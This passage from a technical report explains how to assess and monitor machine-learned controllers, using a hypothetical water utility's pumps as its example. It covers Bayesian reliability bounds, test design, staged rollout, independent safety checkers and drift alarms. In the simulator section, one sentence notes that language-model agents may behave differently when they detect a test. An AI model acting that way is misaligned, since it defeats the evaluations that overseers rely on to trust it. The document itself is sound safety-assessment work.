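With even odds at the start, the method needs almost exactly as much operation as the zero-failure calculation. The saving at 90% also depends on a wide gap between the goal and the claim. If the utility's goal were only 10% stricter than Claim A, the method would need 156 days of operation instead of 16. No record, however long, can support a bound below the goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates that low.

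Failures greatly increase the amount of operation this method requires. After one failure, the least favourable prior places the good controllers at the floor instead of the goal. A failure would be almost impossible at the floor, so it counts heavily against the claim. If the utility sets the floor at one unsafe command per billion station-hours, a single failure raises Claim A's requirement at 90% prior confidence from 16 days to 255. For cars, Zhao and colleagues consider a record with 43 fatalities and a claimed rate 20% below that of human drivers. Even with 90% prior confidence, their method requires 79 billion miles to support the claim, about 16 times RAND's distance.

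### Where the 90% comes from

The bottom row of the table shows the main objection to this method. An assessor who starts out 95% confident of meeting the goal can make Claim B without running any pumps. At 90%, most of the confidence still comes from the prior, so a company could shorten its test by choosing an optimistic prior.

Such confidence is hard to draw from its most obvious source, the supplier's past success. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes in eight projects. In the utility's case, a success would be a controller that met the goal of one unsafe command per million station-hours. A utility of the same size would need 17 years to confirm this for one controller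 by the zero-failure calculation, and about 17,000 years for the goal behind Claim B. The projects would also have to be alike, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

Zhao and colleagues reply that prior confidence can come from outside the learned component. A car can have a separate safety system that does something simple, such as stopping the car, without machine learning. Engineers can verify this system by conventional methods and look up how often similarly verified systems later proved sound. Simulated operation without failures can add to the confidence. Zhao and colleagues also argue that assessors who choose a convenient prior make assumptions, usually without noticing, whereas Zhao's method requires assessors to state each belief and then uses the least favourable interpretation of it.

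The second part of the reply is convincing, because "we are 90% sure that the rate is below one in a million, for these reasons" is much easier to dispute than the shape of a curve. The first part works only if the simple safety system can prevent the failures in the claim. That may be true of Claim B, where a low-pressure switch can start a standby pump whatever the model commands. The safety system doesn't help with Claim A, which counts unsafe commands even when a safety limit blocks them. The utility could sensibly publish its result for several levels of prior confidence, as in the table, and let the regulator decide which row the evidence justifies.

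### Taking the worst answer from many priors

Zhao and colleagues asked how confident an assessor can be that the failure rate is below a bound. It is often more practical to ask whether a system will complete its next few jobs without failing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, answer this question for software that acts only on demand, such as a protection system. The assessor gives probabilities for a few ranges of the failure rate. Each prior distribution that fits these probabilities defines a separate inference problem, which yields a probability that the software will handle its next demands without failing. The assessor uses the lowest of these results.

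In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the assessor wants 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will all succeed. With a uniform prior, which treats every probability of failure from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the assessor needs to see 4,602 demands without failure. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of the probability of failure, and consider every prior that gives those ranges the same probabilities. The requirement rises to 46,861 demands. The increase, which is nine-tenths of the longer test, is needed because the assessor no longer assumes anything about the shape of the prior within each range.

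At the hypothetical utility, the software might decide when to start the standby pumps. If staff tested it once a day at each of the 20 stations, 4,602 demands would take about eight months and 46,861 would take over six years. The uniform prior looks neutral and is easy to defend, so a utility could well adopt it without realising how much it was assuming.

Salako and Muhammad also show that a prior can contain too little information. If the assessor gives probabilities for only two ranges, a single failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. The assessor needs at least three ranges, with evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. Researchers do not yet know how best to obtain such probabilities from mixed evidence.

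The least favourable prior depends on the question. The prior that gives the most cautious answer about a bound on the failure rate can give an optimistic answer about the expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues work through examples in which the prior for each question is mistakenly used for the other. A utility that changes its claim therefore has to search for the least favourable prior again.

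### Records that leave out the type of failure

All these methods use the operating record as it is, and records often show only that something failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied what an assessor loses when the record omits the type of failure. Their example is a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre.

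As long as the monitor makes no mistakes, every version of the calculation requires the same number of correct decisions. After one mistake, an assessor who doesn't know its type can regain 95% confidence after a finite number of further correct decisions, but an assessor who knows the type can never regain it if their only other assumption is that the total error rate can't be zero.

Knowing more leaves the assessor less confident because the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. Suppose the monitor intervened needlessly. Those beliefs are consistent with a good monitor never making this mistake and all its rare errors being of the other kind. In that case, the mistake proves that the monitor isn't good. When the record lists only "one failure", the mistake could have been of either kind, so even the most sceptical assessor can't draw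 that conclusion. The calculation from the coarse record is still the most cautious one possible for that record, but it is more optimistic than a calculation from the full facts would be.

The gap narrows if the assessor has evidence that even a good monitor sometimes makes each kind of mistake. Confidence can then recover, but after a very long clean record, recovery may take about a thousand times as many correct decisions as the assessor would expect from the coarse record.

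These are worst cases with illustrative targets, so they don't mean that published reliability claims are wrong by a factor of a thousand. They show that a cautious formula can't make up for a detail that nobody recorded. Salako and Muhammad suggest that assessors who have only coarse records repeat the detailed calculation for every possible combination of types and use the lowest result. If the utility logged two unsafe commands but not whether each one wrongly started or wrongly stopped a pump, it would calculate its confidence for two wrong starts, two wrong stops and one of each.

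Recording the type at the time is better, though it can be difficult. After a monitor makes a car brake, analysts have to use sensor data to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened. The same is true when a safety limit blocks a pump command. The utility should therefore save each blocked command and the sensor readings from just before it.

In the 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad repeated their analysis for an assessor who is not certain that successive decisions are independent. As the failure-free record grew, this assessor's guaranteed confidence rose at first, then peaked and fell towards zero. A very long failure-free run can mean that the software is good or that conditions have been easy, and the assessor gives the second explanation more weight as the run continues. The smaller the initial doubt, the longer the result stayed close to that of the simple calculation. This gives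 the utility a reason to record the weather, demand and equipment faults alongside its station-hours, so that an assessor can see whether a failure-free year included difficult conditions.

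## Choosing test conditions, simulation and staged release

The 62 failure-free days are evidence for Claim A only if they resemble the year that the claim covers. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the problem with a program that tells photographs of cats and dogs apart. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat photographs and 100 dog photographs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who reverses those numbers measures 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this figure by weighting the result for each animal by its share in Germany.

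Testers often depart from real use on purpose. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes debug testing, which favours hard and suspicious cases to find faults, from acceptance testing, which treats the system as if it were already in service and estimates how often it will fail. Debug testing can find many faults without improving reliability much. Zhao cites a study by Adams of large IBM programs, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2.

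### Building an operational profile

To build an operational profile, the hypothetical utility first lists the conditions that change which command is right or make the readings less trustworthy. These include weather, demand, burst mains, stuck sensors and pumps out for repair. From operators and old incident reports, it will probably learn of some conditions that nobody would find in the sensor data. The utility then estimates how often each condition occurs. Its own logs are enough for common conditions, but it needs longer records, such as weather archives, for rare ones.

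Conditions also occur together. Suppose storms take up 1% of station-hours and power faults 0.5% (invented figures). If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in about 9 of the utility's 175,200 station-hours a year. If a third of the power faults happen during storms, they coincide in about 292. Writing down a probability for every combination soon becomes unmanageable. In a method that Wiesbrock demonstrates on driverless trains, engineers supply only the overall frequency of each condition and rules for how the conditions depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations, but it can't correct a frequency that the engineers got wrong.

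Next, the utility tests the controller under each condition. In the invented example below, each test runs one station for an hour and fails if the controller issues an unsafe command.

| Condition | Share of station-hours | Failure rate in that condition | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weather | 91% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Heatwave | 8% | 0.1% | 0.008% |
| Storm | 1% | 10% | 0.100% |
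| All conditions | 100% | | 0.117% |

The overall rate is the sum of each condition's share times its failure rate,

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃.

The controller operates safely in 99.88% of hours, which a supplier would round to 99.9%. But in a storm that reaches all 20 stations, two stations on average would issue an unsafe command each hour. A supplier who tested only in ordinary weather would report 99.99%, and one who divided the tests equally among the three conditions but forgot to weight the results by how often each condition occurs would report 96.6%.

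Sampling in proportion to the profile is simplest but produces few storms. Of 3,000 test hours, 30 would be stormy and about three of those would fail, which leaves a 95% confidence interval for the storm failure rate of roughly 2% to 27%. Testing 1,000 hours in each condition narrows the interval to about 8% to 12%, provided the storm hours come from many different storms. The utility then multiplies each condition's failure rate by that condition's real share, as in the formula.

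An equal split can leave too few tests in ordinary weather. A thousand hours without a failure rule out only failure rates above 0.3%, and a rate of 0.3% over the 91% of the year with ordinary weather would more than double the total in the table. Common conditions therefore need many tests too, even if the controller rarely fails in them.

The shares are also estimates, and doubling the storms' share would nearly double the overall failure rate. If a utility publishes the failure rate for each condition, others can recalculate the overall rate when the climate or the network changes. The utility should also set a maximum rate for each condition, because storm failures tend to hit many stations at once, when operators are busiest.

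Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, apply the same idea to data from operation. They divide the operating domain into situations, such as "rain, low wind, daytime", and keep a separate estimate for each. A success or failure updates only the situation in which it happened. If the software can't tell which situation it was in, it splits the evidence among the candidates according to their probability. Each estimate carries an uncertainty, which for a safe-or-unsafe outcome is normally

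2 / (n + 2)

after n observations. So 998 hours of ordinary weather leave an uncertainty of 0.2%, and eight hours of storm leave 20%. Herd and colleagues tried the method on artificial data and on a program that detects people in driving images. They report that a single pooled failure rate hid both weak conditions and gaps in the data.

Dividing the data this way soon leaves little for each situation. Six yes-or-no conditions produce 64 situations, and the utility may not see some of them for years. The formula also overstates the amount of evidence, because it counts every hour of a storm separately.

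Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, add a check on small variations around each tested input. For the utility, this would mean checking whether a command that is right at a reservoir level of 3.00 metres is still right at 2.98. At the time, they knew of only two other works that explicitly used the operational profile to test learned components.

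### Scenario tests and when to stop

Makers of driverless cars stage rare conditions in simulators, on test tracks or on roads rather than wait for them to occur. One scenario might have a pedestrian step out from behind a van. The utility's equivalent could be a main that bursts during a storm while a level sensor is stuck.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that testers have no sound rule for when to stop. Nobody can try every combination of conditions, so testers often stop once they have covered a chosen set of categories. But coverage depends on how they divide continuous quantities such as speed or rainfall, and even full coverage doesn't give the probability of a crash. Zhao and colleagues propose estimating the probability of failure per scenario, with scenarios drawn at the frequencies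 of real use. In their models, neither staged scenarios nor ordinary driving is always the better test, because staged scenarios can uncover more faults while ordinary driving tends to reveal the faults that most often cause failures.

*WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a rule for when to stop testing in simulated driving. Testers may stop when, over a recent batch of runs, coverage has barely grown, hardly any new kinds of failure have appeared, and the uncertainty interval around the failure probability is narrow. They choose the tolerances. There must also be no unresolved gap in any required category, and few runs with errors caused by the simulator.

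This is a reasonable test of whether more runs would add much, but it doesn't show that the controller is good enough. The controller in the table could pass with a storm failure rate of 10%, provided that rate was measured very precisely. The utility should also require the upper end of the interval to lie below a set limit in every condition where it plans to use the controller.

### What a simulator adds

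A simulator can test the controller in a hundred severe storms in an afternoon without risking anyone's water supply. The controller's commands also affect the simulated readings it receives next, which doesn't happen when old readings are replayed.

To check the simulator, the utility can run it on the weather, demand and pump commands from past events that engineers didn't use to build it, and compare the simulated pressures with the measured ones. It should also compare predicted failures with actual ones, since small errors in pressure may matter a great deal near a limit. Suppose the simulator predicts three unsafe commands for a trial period and the controller issues nine (invented figures). If the expected number were really three, nine or more would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time, so the simulator is probably too lenient.

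A simulator's agreement with the real system on ordinary days is weak evidence that it will be accurate in storms. Zhao and colleagues offer a formal measure of how well synthetic tests reproduce real risk, but they call it a first step and find that rigorous methods for translating a simulator's fidelity into risk are still lacking. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends extensive simulation alongside live tests, with data analysis to validate the models. Language-model agents are harder to test because they may behave differently when they detect a test.

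Simulators are especially useful for importance sampling, which means testing failure-prone conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Each result receives the weight

(frequency in real use) / (frequency in the test).

If storms make up 1% of real hours and 50% of simulated ones, each storm failure counts as 0.01/0.5 = 1/50 of a failure. In 10,000 simulated hours, the controller from the table would fail in about 500 of the 5,000 storm hours. These count as 10 failures, or 0.1% of all hours, which matches the table. Simulating storms in only 1% of hours would give the same answer on average, but from only about ten failures, with a typical error of around 30% instead of 4%.

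The correction fails if the simulator leaves out a cause of failure. Suppose that of the 10% storm failure rate, 4 percentage points come from pressure surges and 6 from radio links that drop out in heavy rain, but the simulator doesn't include radio links. After 5,000 simulated storm hours, the utility would estimate a rate of 4%, with a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 4.5%. A hundred times as many runs would narrow the interval to about 3.95% to 4.05%, but it would still be centered on 4% instead of 10%. Reweighting can't fix this, because the simulator produces no radio failures to weight. The utility can discover the omission only through real operation or if an engineer thinks of radio links.

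### When many operators automate

A controller that passes every test on its own can also cause trouble once its neighbours adopt similar ones. The RAND grid simulations mentioned earlier explore this possibility. The working paper behind them, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), models a grid as a game between generators, which choose how much power to produce, and aggregators, which choose how much to take for their customers. At each step, one randomly chosen operator may change its decision. It usually picks a profitable option but occasionally a poor one. The researchers scored the grid by the combined payoff of all operators, with a penalty when supply and demand didn't match.

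In the simulations, some operators had one of four advantages that AI might bring: more options to choose from, more frequent decisions, fewer lost connections, or a stronger tendency to pick the best option. The number of AI operators varied for each advantage, and each setting was simulated 50 times for 1,000 steps.

Only the wider choice of options caused the decline. Operators without AI could consider only small changes to their current output or load, while those with AI could consider every possible level. With few AI operators, the grid improved slowly and stayed near its best. With many, it improved faster, but in more of the runs it fell to a much lower level and tended to stay there. RAND's summary emphasises that operators without AI had trouble responding, but Tapia and colleagues also point to the AI operators' moves. A poor small change did little damage and the next operator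 could easily make up for it, but a poor choice from the full range could be too large to correct. When the researchers limited the AI operators to small changes too, the decline disappeared, although the grid settled somewhat below its best level.

This model represents "AI" as a longer list of options and includes no trained model. Tapia and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the published model they started from, and their version doesn't include overloaded lines or cascading blackouts. Still, the mechanism is plausible for pumping stations that share mains, where a large change at one station alters the pressure at the next. The utility should simulate all 20 stations under the learned controller before using it at more than a few, and test whether limiting the size of each change makes the network steadier.

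### Replay, shadow operation, trial and expansion

In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gave a simple calculation that shows why even a thorough analysis should lead to a cautious start. Suppose engineers conclude that a system has a one-in-ten-million chance of a mishap per mission, but there is a 10% chance that their analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in a hundred. The overall chance is

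0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

and nearly all of it comes from the doubt about the analysis. Safe operation under strict monitoring, without surprises, reduces that doubt. A staged release lets the utility gain this experience while little is at stake. The figures in this plan are invented.

| Stage | What the controller does | Stop and go back if | Move on when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Processes three years of recorded readings | It issues an unsafe command, or nobody can explain why a command differs from the old one | Staff have replayed every recorded storm, burst main and sensor fault |
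| Shadow operation | Reads live data at all 20 stations, but its commands go only to a log | A logged command is unsafe | It has completed 62 days without one, including at least three separate storms |
| Limited trial | Runs two stations with large reservoirs, with an operator on duty | It issues an unsafe command, even if a safety limit blocks it | It has completed 90 days without one, and operators have practised taking over |
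| Expansion | Runs five stations, then ten, then all 20 | Any of these events occurs, or pressure swings grow at neighbouring stations | Each step has run its planned length without such an event |

As with the zero-failure test, the utility has to set these rules in advance. Going back after a single unsafe command is strict, and the utility could instead choose the 99-day version, which allows one unsafe command.

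The storm requirement could keep the controller in shadow operation through a dry summer, however many hours it runs. In that case, the utility could start the trial in ordinary weather only and return control to the old pump timers whenever a storm approaches. This is safer than assuming the controller can handle storms, but the utility would also need to test the handovers.

Shadow operation is a large improvement on replay because the data include current sensors, network delays and demand. But the old system still controls the pumps, so shadow operation never tests the learned controller on reservoir levels produced by its own decisions. Several slightly low pump settings might each look harmless in the log but together leave a district short of water by evening. Detecting this requires a simulation or a trial in which the learned controller runs the pumps.

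### Confidence bootstrapping

At each stage of a release, someone has to decide how much operation to allow in the next. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much longer a system can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen limit. They call this the confidence horizon. Each period of safe operation extends the horizon, which permits further operation.

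The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no defect capable of causing the mishap. If it does have one, its failure rate could be anything, so the method assumes the least favourable. Let x be the chance that a defective system would have got through the past operation without a mishap. If the next period is k times as long as the past one, the chance that it passes without a mishap is

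(P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)) / (P + (1 − P)x),

and the assessor uses the value of x that makes this smallest. A very bad system would probably have failed already, and a nearly perfect one is unlikely to fail soon, so the worst case lies in between. For 95% confidence, the table by Bishop and colleagues gives these values:

| Length of the next period, compared with past operation | Probability of no defect needed at the start |
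|---|---|
| Half as long | 72% |
| Equally long | 82% |
| 5 times as long | 92% |
| 10 times as long | 93% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

Suppose that, for the utility, the mishap is a dangerous pressure loss and the assessor starts at 82%. The 90-day trial at two stations provides 4,320 station-hours, so the horizon is another 4,320. The utility would reach it in 90 days at two stations, 36 days at five or nine days at all 20. If it runs five stations for 36 days, it doubles its total and can then run ten stations for 36 days, then all 20 for another 36.

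Each of these three steps allows up to a 5% chance of a dangerous pressure loss, or about 14% across all three. For the last step, the 5% limit corresponds to roughly 30 times the rate Claim B allows. The method can therefore limit the risk of each expansion, but a successful rollout at this pace would be far from enough to establish Claim B.

Steady growth also shortens the horizon in calendar time. If a fleet starts from nothing and gains vehicles at a constant rate, its total operation grows with the square of time, and the horizon is √(k + 1) − 1 times the period already completed. With k = 5, a year of safe operation supports about another 1.45 years instead of five. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, a fleet has five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts the horizon to 10 months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps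 the horizon from falling below 15.4 months.

As with conservative Bayesian inference, the starting probability is the hardest part to defend. Bishop and colleagues doubt that complex software relying on machine learning can generally have a substantial chance of being free of relevant defects, so the utility would have to base its 82% on the safety limits. The calculation also assumes that the software and its conditions of use stay the same. A single mishap reduces the confidence to zero.

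Expansion changes the conditions of use because the new stations differ from the trial stations. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines how much of a driverless car's record carries over to a new operating domain. In its example, an assessor starts out 80% confident that the car meets its target and has good reason to think the new domain is easier. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new domain, the assessor is 84% confident. Adding a record of 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old domain raises this only to 90%, and a longer record would add little.

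The utility's trial results would tell it less about its other stations, because the trial stations have large reservoirs and are easier to run than most. They are still the right place to start, since a mistake there does the least harm. But each later step should include at least one difficult station, such as the hilltop district's, so that the hardest ones aren't all left to the final step.

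## Independent safety limits and live monitoring

A staged release limits the harm from unsafe commands but can't rule them out, so the hypothetical utility also needs a way to catch them as they occur. In a common arrangement, the learned controller proposes a command, a simpler program or device checks it, and a fallback takes over if the command fails the check. In the driverless-car design that Salako and Muhammad use as their example, these parts are called the doer, the checker and the fallback. At the utility, the old pump timers could serve as the fallback.

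### The Simplex architecture

The best-known early form of this arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed to make software upgrades safer. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995), Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi observed that many factories kept outdated software because an error in an upgrade could stop production. In one example, a plant never adopted a better process because the last change to the control code had shut down the line.

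The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority output. But identical copies share every design error. Upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect, and upgrading a majority brings the system down if the new version has a bug. Simplex allows the old and new programs to issue different commands as long as both keep the plant within the same safety requirements.

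Engineers first divide the plant's possible states into operational states, mishap states and the hazardous states between them. For a reservoir, the hazardous states would be levels too low for normal operation but high enough to keep the mains under pressure. A trusted safety unit handles all communication between the new program and the equipment, so it can cut the program off. In a demonstration, a computer balanced a rod upright while audience members inserted bugs of their choice into the control program. Sha and colleagues report that control could improve but not get worse.

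Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that the checker only has to establish whether the simple controller could still recover after a command, not whether the command is the best one. It rejects any command that might take the plant beyond the point of recovery and allows the rest. The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its main flight-control software should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler backup, based on the control laws of the 747, can handle. Engineers still have to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs in time, and that it works despite the faults they expect.

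The utility therefore has to switch to the fallback while it still has time to work. Suppose, using invented figures, that the mains begin to lose pressure when a reservoir falls to 2.0 metres, and that the level can fall by 0.6 metres an hour with the pumps off. The next reading may take five minutes to arrive and the fallback pumps another ten to reach full flow, during which the level can drop by up to 0.15 metres. If the sensor can also read 0.1 metres too high, the fallback has to take over at a reading of 2.25 metres or above. The fallback pumps must also be able to supply at least as much water as customers use and leaks lose. After a large burst they may not be able to, and a checker cannot make up for the missing capacity.

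### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data-centre cooling system is an early large deployment of a learned controller constrained by separate safety limits. DeepMind (2016), Google's AI laboratory, announced a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how, two years later, Google let the software apply its settings directly. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded actions whose effects were too uncertain and checked the rest against limits that the operators had set. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out.

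If the software broke a limit, the system switched smoothly to a neutral state, and staff could return to conventional rules at any time. Google also deliberately restricted the software to a narrow range of settings, which gave up some possible savings. Even so, the improvement over earlier performance grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give more detail about a similar algorithm, which they used in the experiments in commercial buildings mentioned earlier. They trained several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points. At each step, the software sampled 100,000 permitted actions and rejected an action if

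μ + ασ > u,

where μ is the networks' average prediction for a measured quantity, σ is how much the networks disagree, α sets the degree of caution and u is the upper limit. Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 10 °C, the average prediction is 8 °C and α is 2 (invented figures). The action passes if σ is 0.5, because 8 + 2 × 0.5 = 9, and fails if σ is 1.5, because the sum is then 11.

This filter is useful but not independent of the controller, since the same networks are used to choose and check each action. If the training data left out some condition, the networks may all make the same wrong prediction. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the filter keeps future readings within their limits only if the prediction model is correct. The building's own control system therefore ran separate safety checks and could change an action before passing it to the equipment. The experiments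 saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other.

It is unclear how much of Google's cooling the software controls today. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes a deployment across the company's global fleet, whereas Gamble and Gao claimed only "multiple" data centres. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports that cooling and other overheads added 9% to the fleet's computing energy in 2025, compared with 54% in an industry survey, but it doesn't mention learned control. There is also some doubt about whether the software uses reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count it as confirmed, although Luo and colleagues, most of them from DeepMind and Google, call their own similar algorithm reinforcement learning.

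Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the industry still cites Google's 2016 savings as its benchmark. To judge reliability, it would be more useful to know how often the local system blocked an action and how often the plant switched to its neutral state. Gamble and Gao call the operation safe and dependable but give neither count. Google's experience therefore shows that the arrangement is practical at scale, but it doesn't provide a failure rate that the utility could use.

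### How the arrangement makes Claim B testable

Confirming Claim B directly would take the 20 stations 171 years. Suppose each station also has a pressure trip, a low-pressure switch that starts a standby pump whatever the controller commands. If unsafe commands occur at most once in 10,000 station-hours, and the trip fails at most once in 1,000 demands, the rate of dangerous pressure losses is at most

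10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per station-hour,

which is Claim B's bound. This assumes that every unsafe command would cause a dangerous pressure loss if the trip failed. That is pessimistic, because stored water and alert operators would prevent some of them.

The utility can test both parts. Claim A already covers the first, which takes 62 days without an unsafe command. The second part, the trip, needs about 3,000 tests without a failure (3.0/0.001 by the zero-failure formula), which takes 150 days at one test per station per day.

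Each result has 95% confidence. Adding the two 5% risks of error gives a joint confidence of at least 90%, which is below the 95% in Claim B. Extending the tests to 77 days of operation and about 3,700 trip tests would limit each risk to 2.5% and raise the joint confidence to at least 95%. The extra testing isn't needed if the utility sets both pass marks in advance. A system that doesn't meet Claim B must have at least one part that is worse than its own limit, and that part has at most a 5% chance of passing its test. The 90% figure applies if the utility calculates its limits afterwards from the data.

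The trip tests must cover the whole chain, from the pressure sensor to the water leaving the standby pump, and must continue after the controller enters service. A trip can develop a hidden fault, such as a seized valve, and stay broken until somebody tests it. Suppose this happens once in 12,000 hours on average (an invented figure). With daily tests, the fault lasts half a day on average, so the trip is out of order for 12 hours in every 12,000, or one in 1,000. With monthly tests, it is out of order for about 365 hours in every 12,000, or 3%. The same trip would then miss its target by a factor of 30, and so would Claim B.

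### Common causes

Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the trip is no more likely to fail during an unsafe command than at any other time, which may well be false. For example, if the controller and the trip share a pressure sensor that sticks at a normal reading, the controller may stop a pump that the district needs, and the trip won't detect the falling pressure.

Let c be the share of unsafe commands whose cause also disables the trip. The rate of dangerous pressure losses is then

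10⁻⁴ × [c + (1 − c) × 10⁻³].

| Share of unsafe commands that also disable the trip | Dangerous rate compared with Claim B | Expected frequency across the utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | Equal | Once in 57 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 times higher | Once in 29 years |
| 1 in 100 | 11 times higher | Once in 5 years |
| 1 in 10 | About 100 times higher | Once in 7 months |

Trip tests may not reveal that the trip and the controller share a sensor. If a technician tests the trip by lowering the pressure at a working sensor, the trip will pass 3,000 times in a row whether or not the controller uses that sensor too.

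The utility also can't measure c by waiting. To show with 95% confidence that c is below one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 unsafe commands, none of which coincided with a disabled trip. At one every 21 days, these would take 171 years to occur, exactly as long as testing Claim B directly. After the split, operation still can't confirm the assumption that the two parts fail independently. The split still helps, because engineers can examine and change the things that make the parts fail together.

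A good trip would have its own sensor at a different point on the main, and its own wiring and power supply. It wouldn't share software updates with the controller, and different technicians would calibrate the two. The utility can also deliberately send the controller false readings and frozen values, or cut its power, and check that the trip still works. As with a simulator, these trials only cover causes of failure that someone thought of.

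Even well-separated equipment could fail in a storm. If the storm leads the controller to stop pumps at all 20 stations, the trips will try to start 20 standby pumps at once, possibly on a weakened power supply. Testing one station at a time would not reveal this problem, so the utility should also test groups of stations that share a supply.

### Programs and models that fail together

A software checker can fail on the same inputs as the software it checks, even if a different team or supplier wrote it. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program, and 23 of these were correct on more than 99.9% of the test inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Some inputs were harder, and different programmers made similar mistakes on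 them.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes, which matters if a utility uses one to review another's commands or code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

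The coding benchmark by Wu and colleagues also suggests that different models tend to fail on the same tasks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each succeeded on about 25% of tasks. If their successes had been independent, at least one of them would have succeeded on about 44%, but it took all six agents together to reach that figure.

None of these experiments involved pumps, and they can't provide a value of c for the utility. They show that a different author or supplier isn't enough to make a checker independent. A pressure switch that works on a simple physical principle is a better choice than a second neural network that reads the same sensors, and it is much easier to test.

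### Early warning

Even well-tested limits need monitoring, because the controller they constrain can get worse. Engineers use the term "drift" for a change in inputs or conditions that makes earlier evidence less applicable. At Claim A's bound, the utility has an unsafe command about every 21 days. If the rate doubles, it has one about every 10 days, but that change is hard to detect from a handful of events.

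Suppose the utility raises an alarm when it counts at least seven unsafe commands in 62 days. A controller exactly at the bound would trigger a false alarm in about 3% of such periods. If its rate of unsafe commands then doubled, the alarm would have only a 39% chance of sounding in the first 62 days. To raise that chance to 79% with a similar false-alarm rate, the utility would have to count for about six months and set the threshold at 15.

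The utility therefore needs signs that occur more often than failures. Input drift is one of them. To measure it, engineers divide a reading into bands and compare each band's recent share, a, with its share in the training data, b. A common index adds up

(a − b) × ln(a/b)

over all the bands. If low, medium and high water demand made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the training data but 30%, 30% and 40% of last week's readings, the index is 0.10 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.24. Credit analysts, who use the index widely, often treat values above 0.25 as a large change. The utility should set its own threshold by calculating the index for past years and seeing how much it varies between ordinary seasons.

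Checking one input at a time can miss new combinations. High demand and freezing weather may each have occurred before, but not together. Input drift can also be harmless, and the controller can perform worse even when its inputs haven't drifted. For example, a worn pump moves less water for the same command, even if demand and weather look the same as before.

If a controller predicts the results of its commands, as the cooling software does, the utility can catch this by comparing each predicted pressure with the pressure measured five minutes later. With 5,760 commands a day, a growing error should show up within hours or days if the sensor is accurate.

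Model uncertainty, such as the disagreement σ between several networks, is also useful to monitor. A rise in σ suggests that the controller is operating in conditions its training covered poorly. A low σ is weaker evidence, since networks trained on the same data can make the same error.

Limit activations give the most direct early warning if the utility also sets a warning line inside the safety limit. Suppose the controller's commands normally cross this line twice a day in total across the 20 stations (another invented figure), and the utility raises an alarm at 21 crossings in a week. If crossings doubled, the alarm would have about a 93% chance of sounding within the first week. Counting crossings is much faster than counting unsafe commands, but it helps only if the two tend to rise together, which the utility would have to check against its trial data. One storm can cause many crossings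 at once, so the alarm would need a separate threshold for stormy weeks.

A working limit also lets the utility collect evidence safely. Herd and colleagues call the outputs of a component running in shadow mode or inside a safety envelope "safe probes", because engineers can count the component's mistakes without anyone being harmed. The utility should sort the crossings and blocked commands by condition, as it does test failures.

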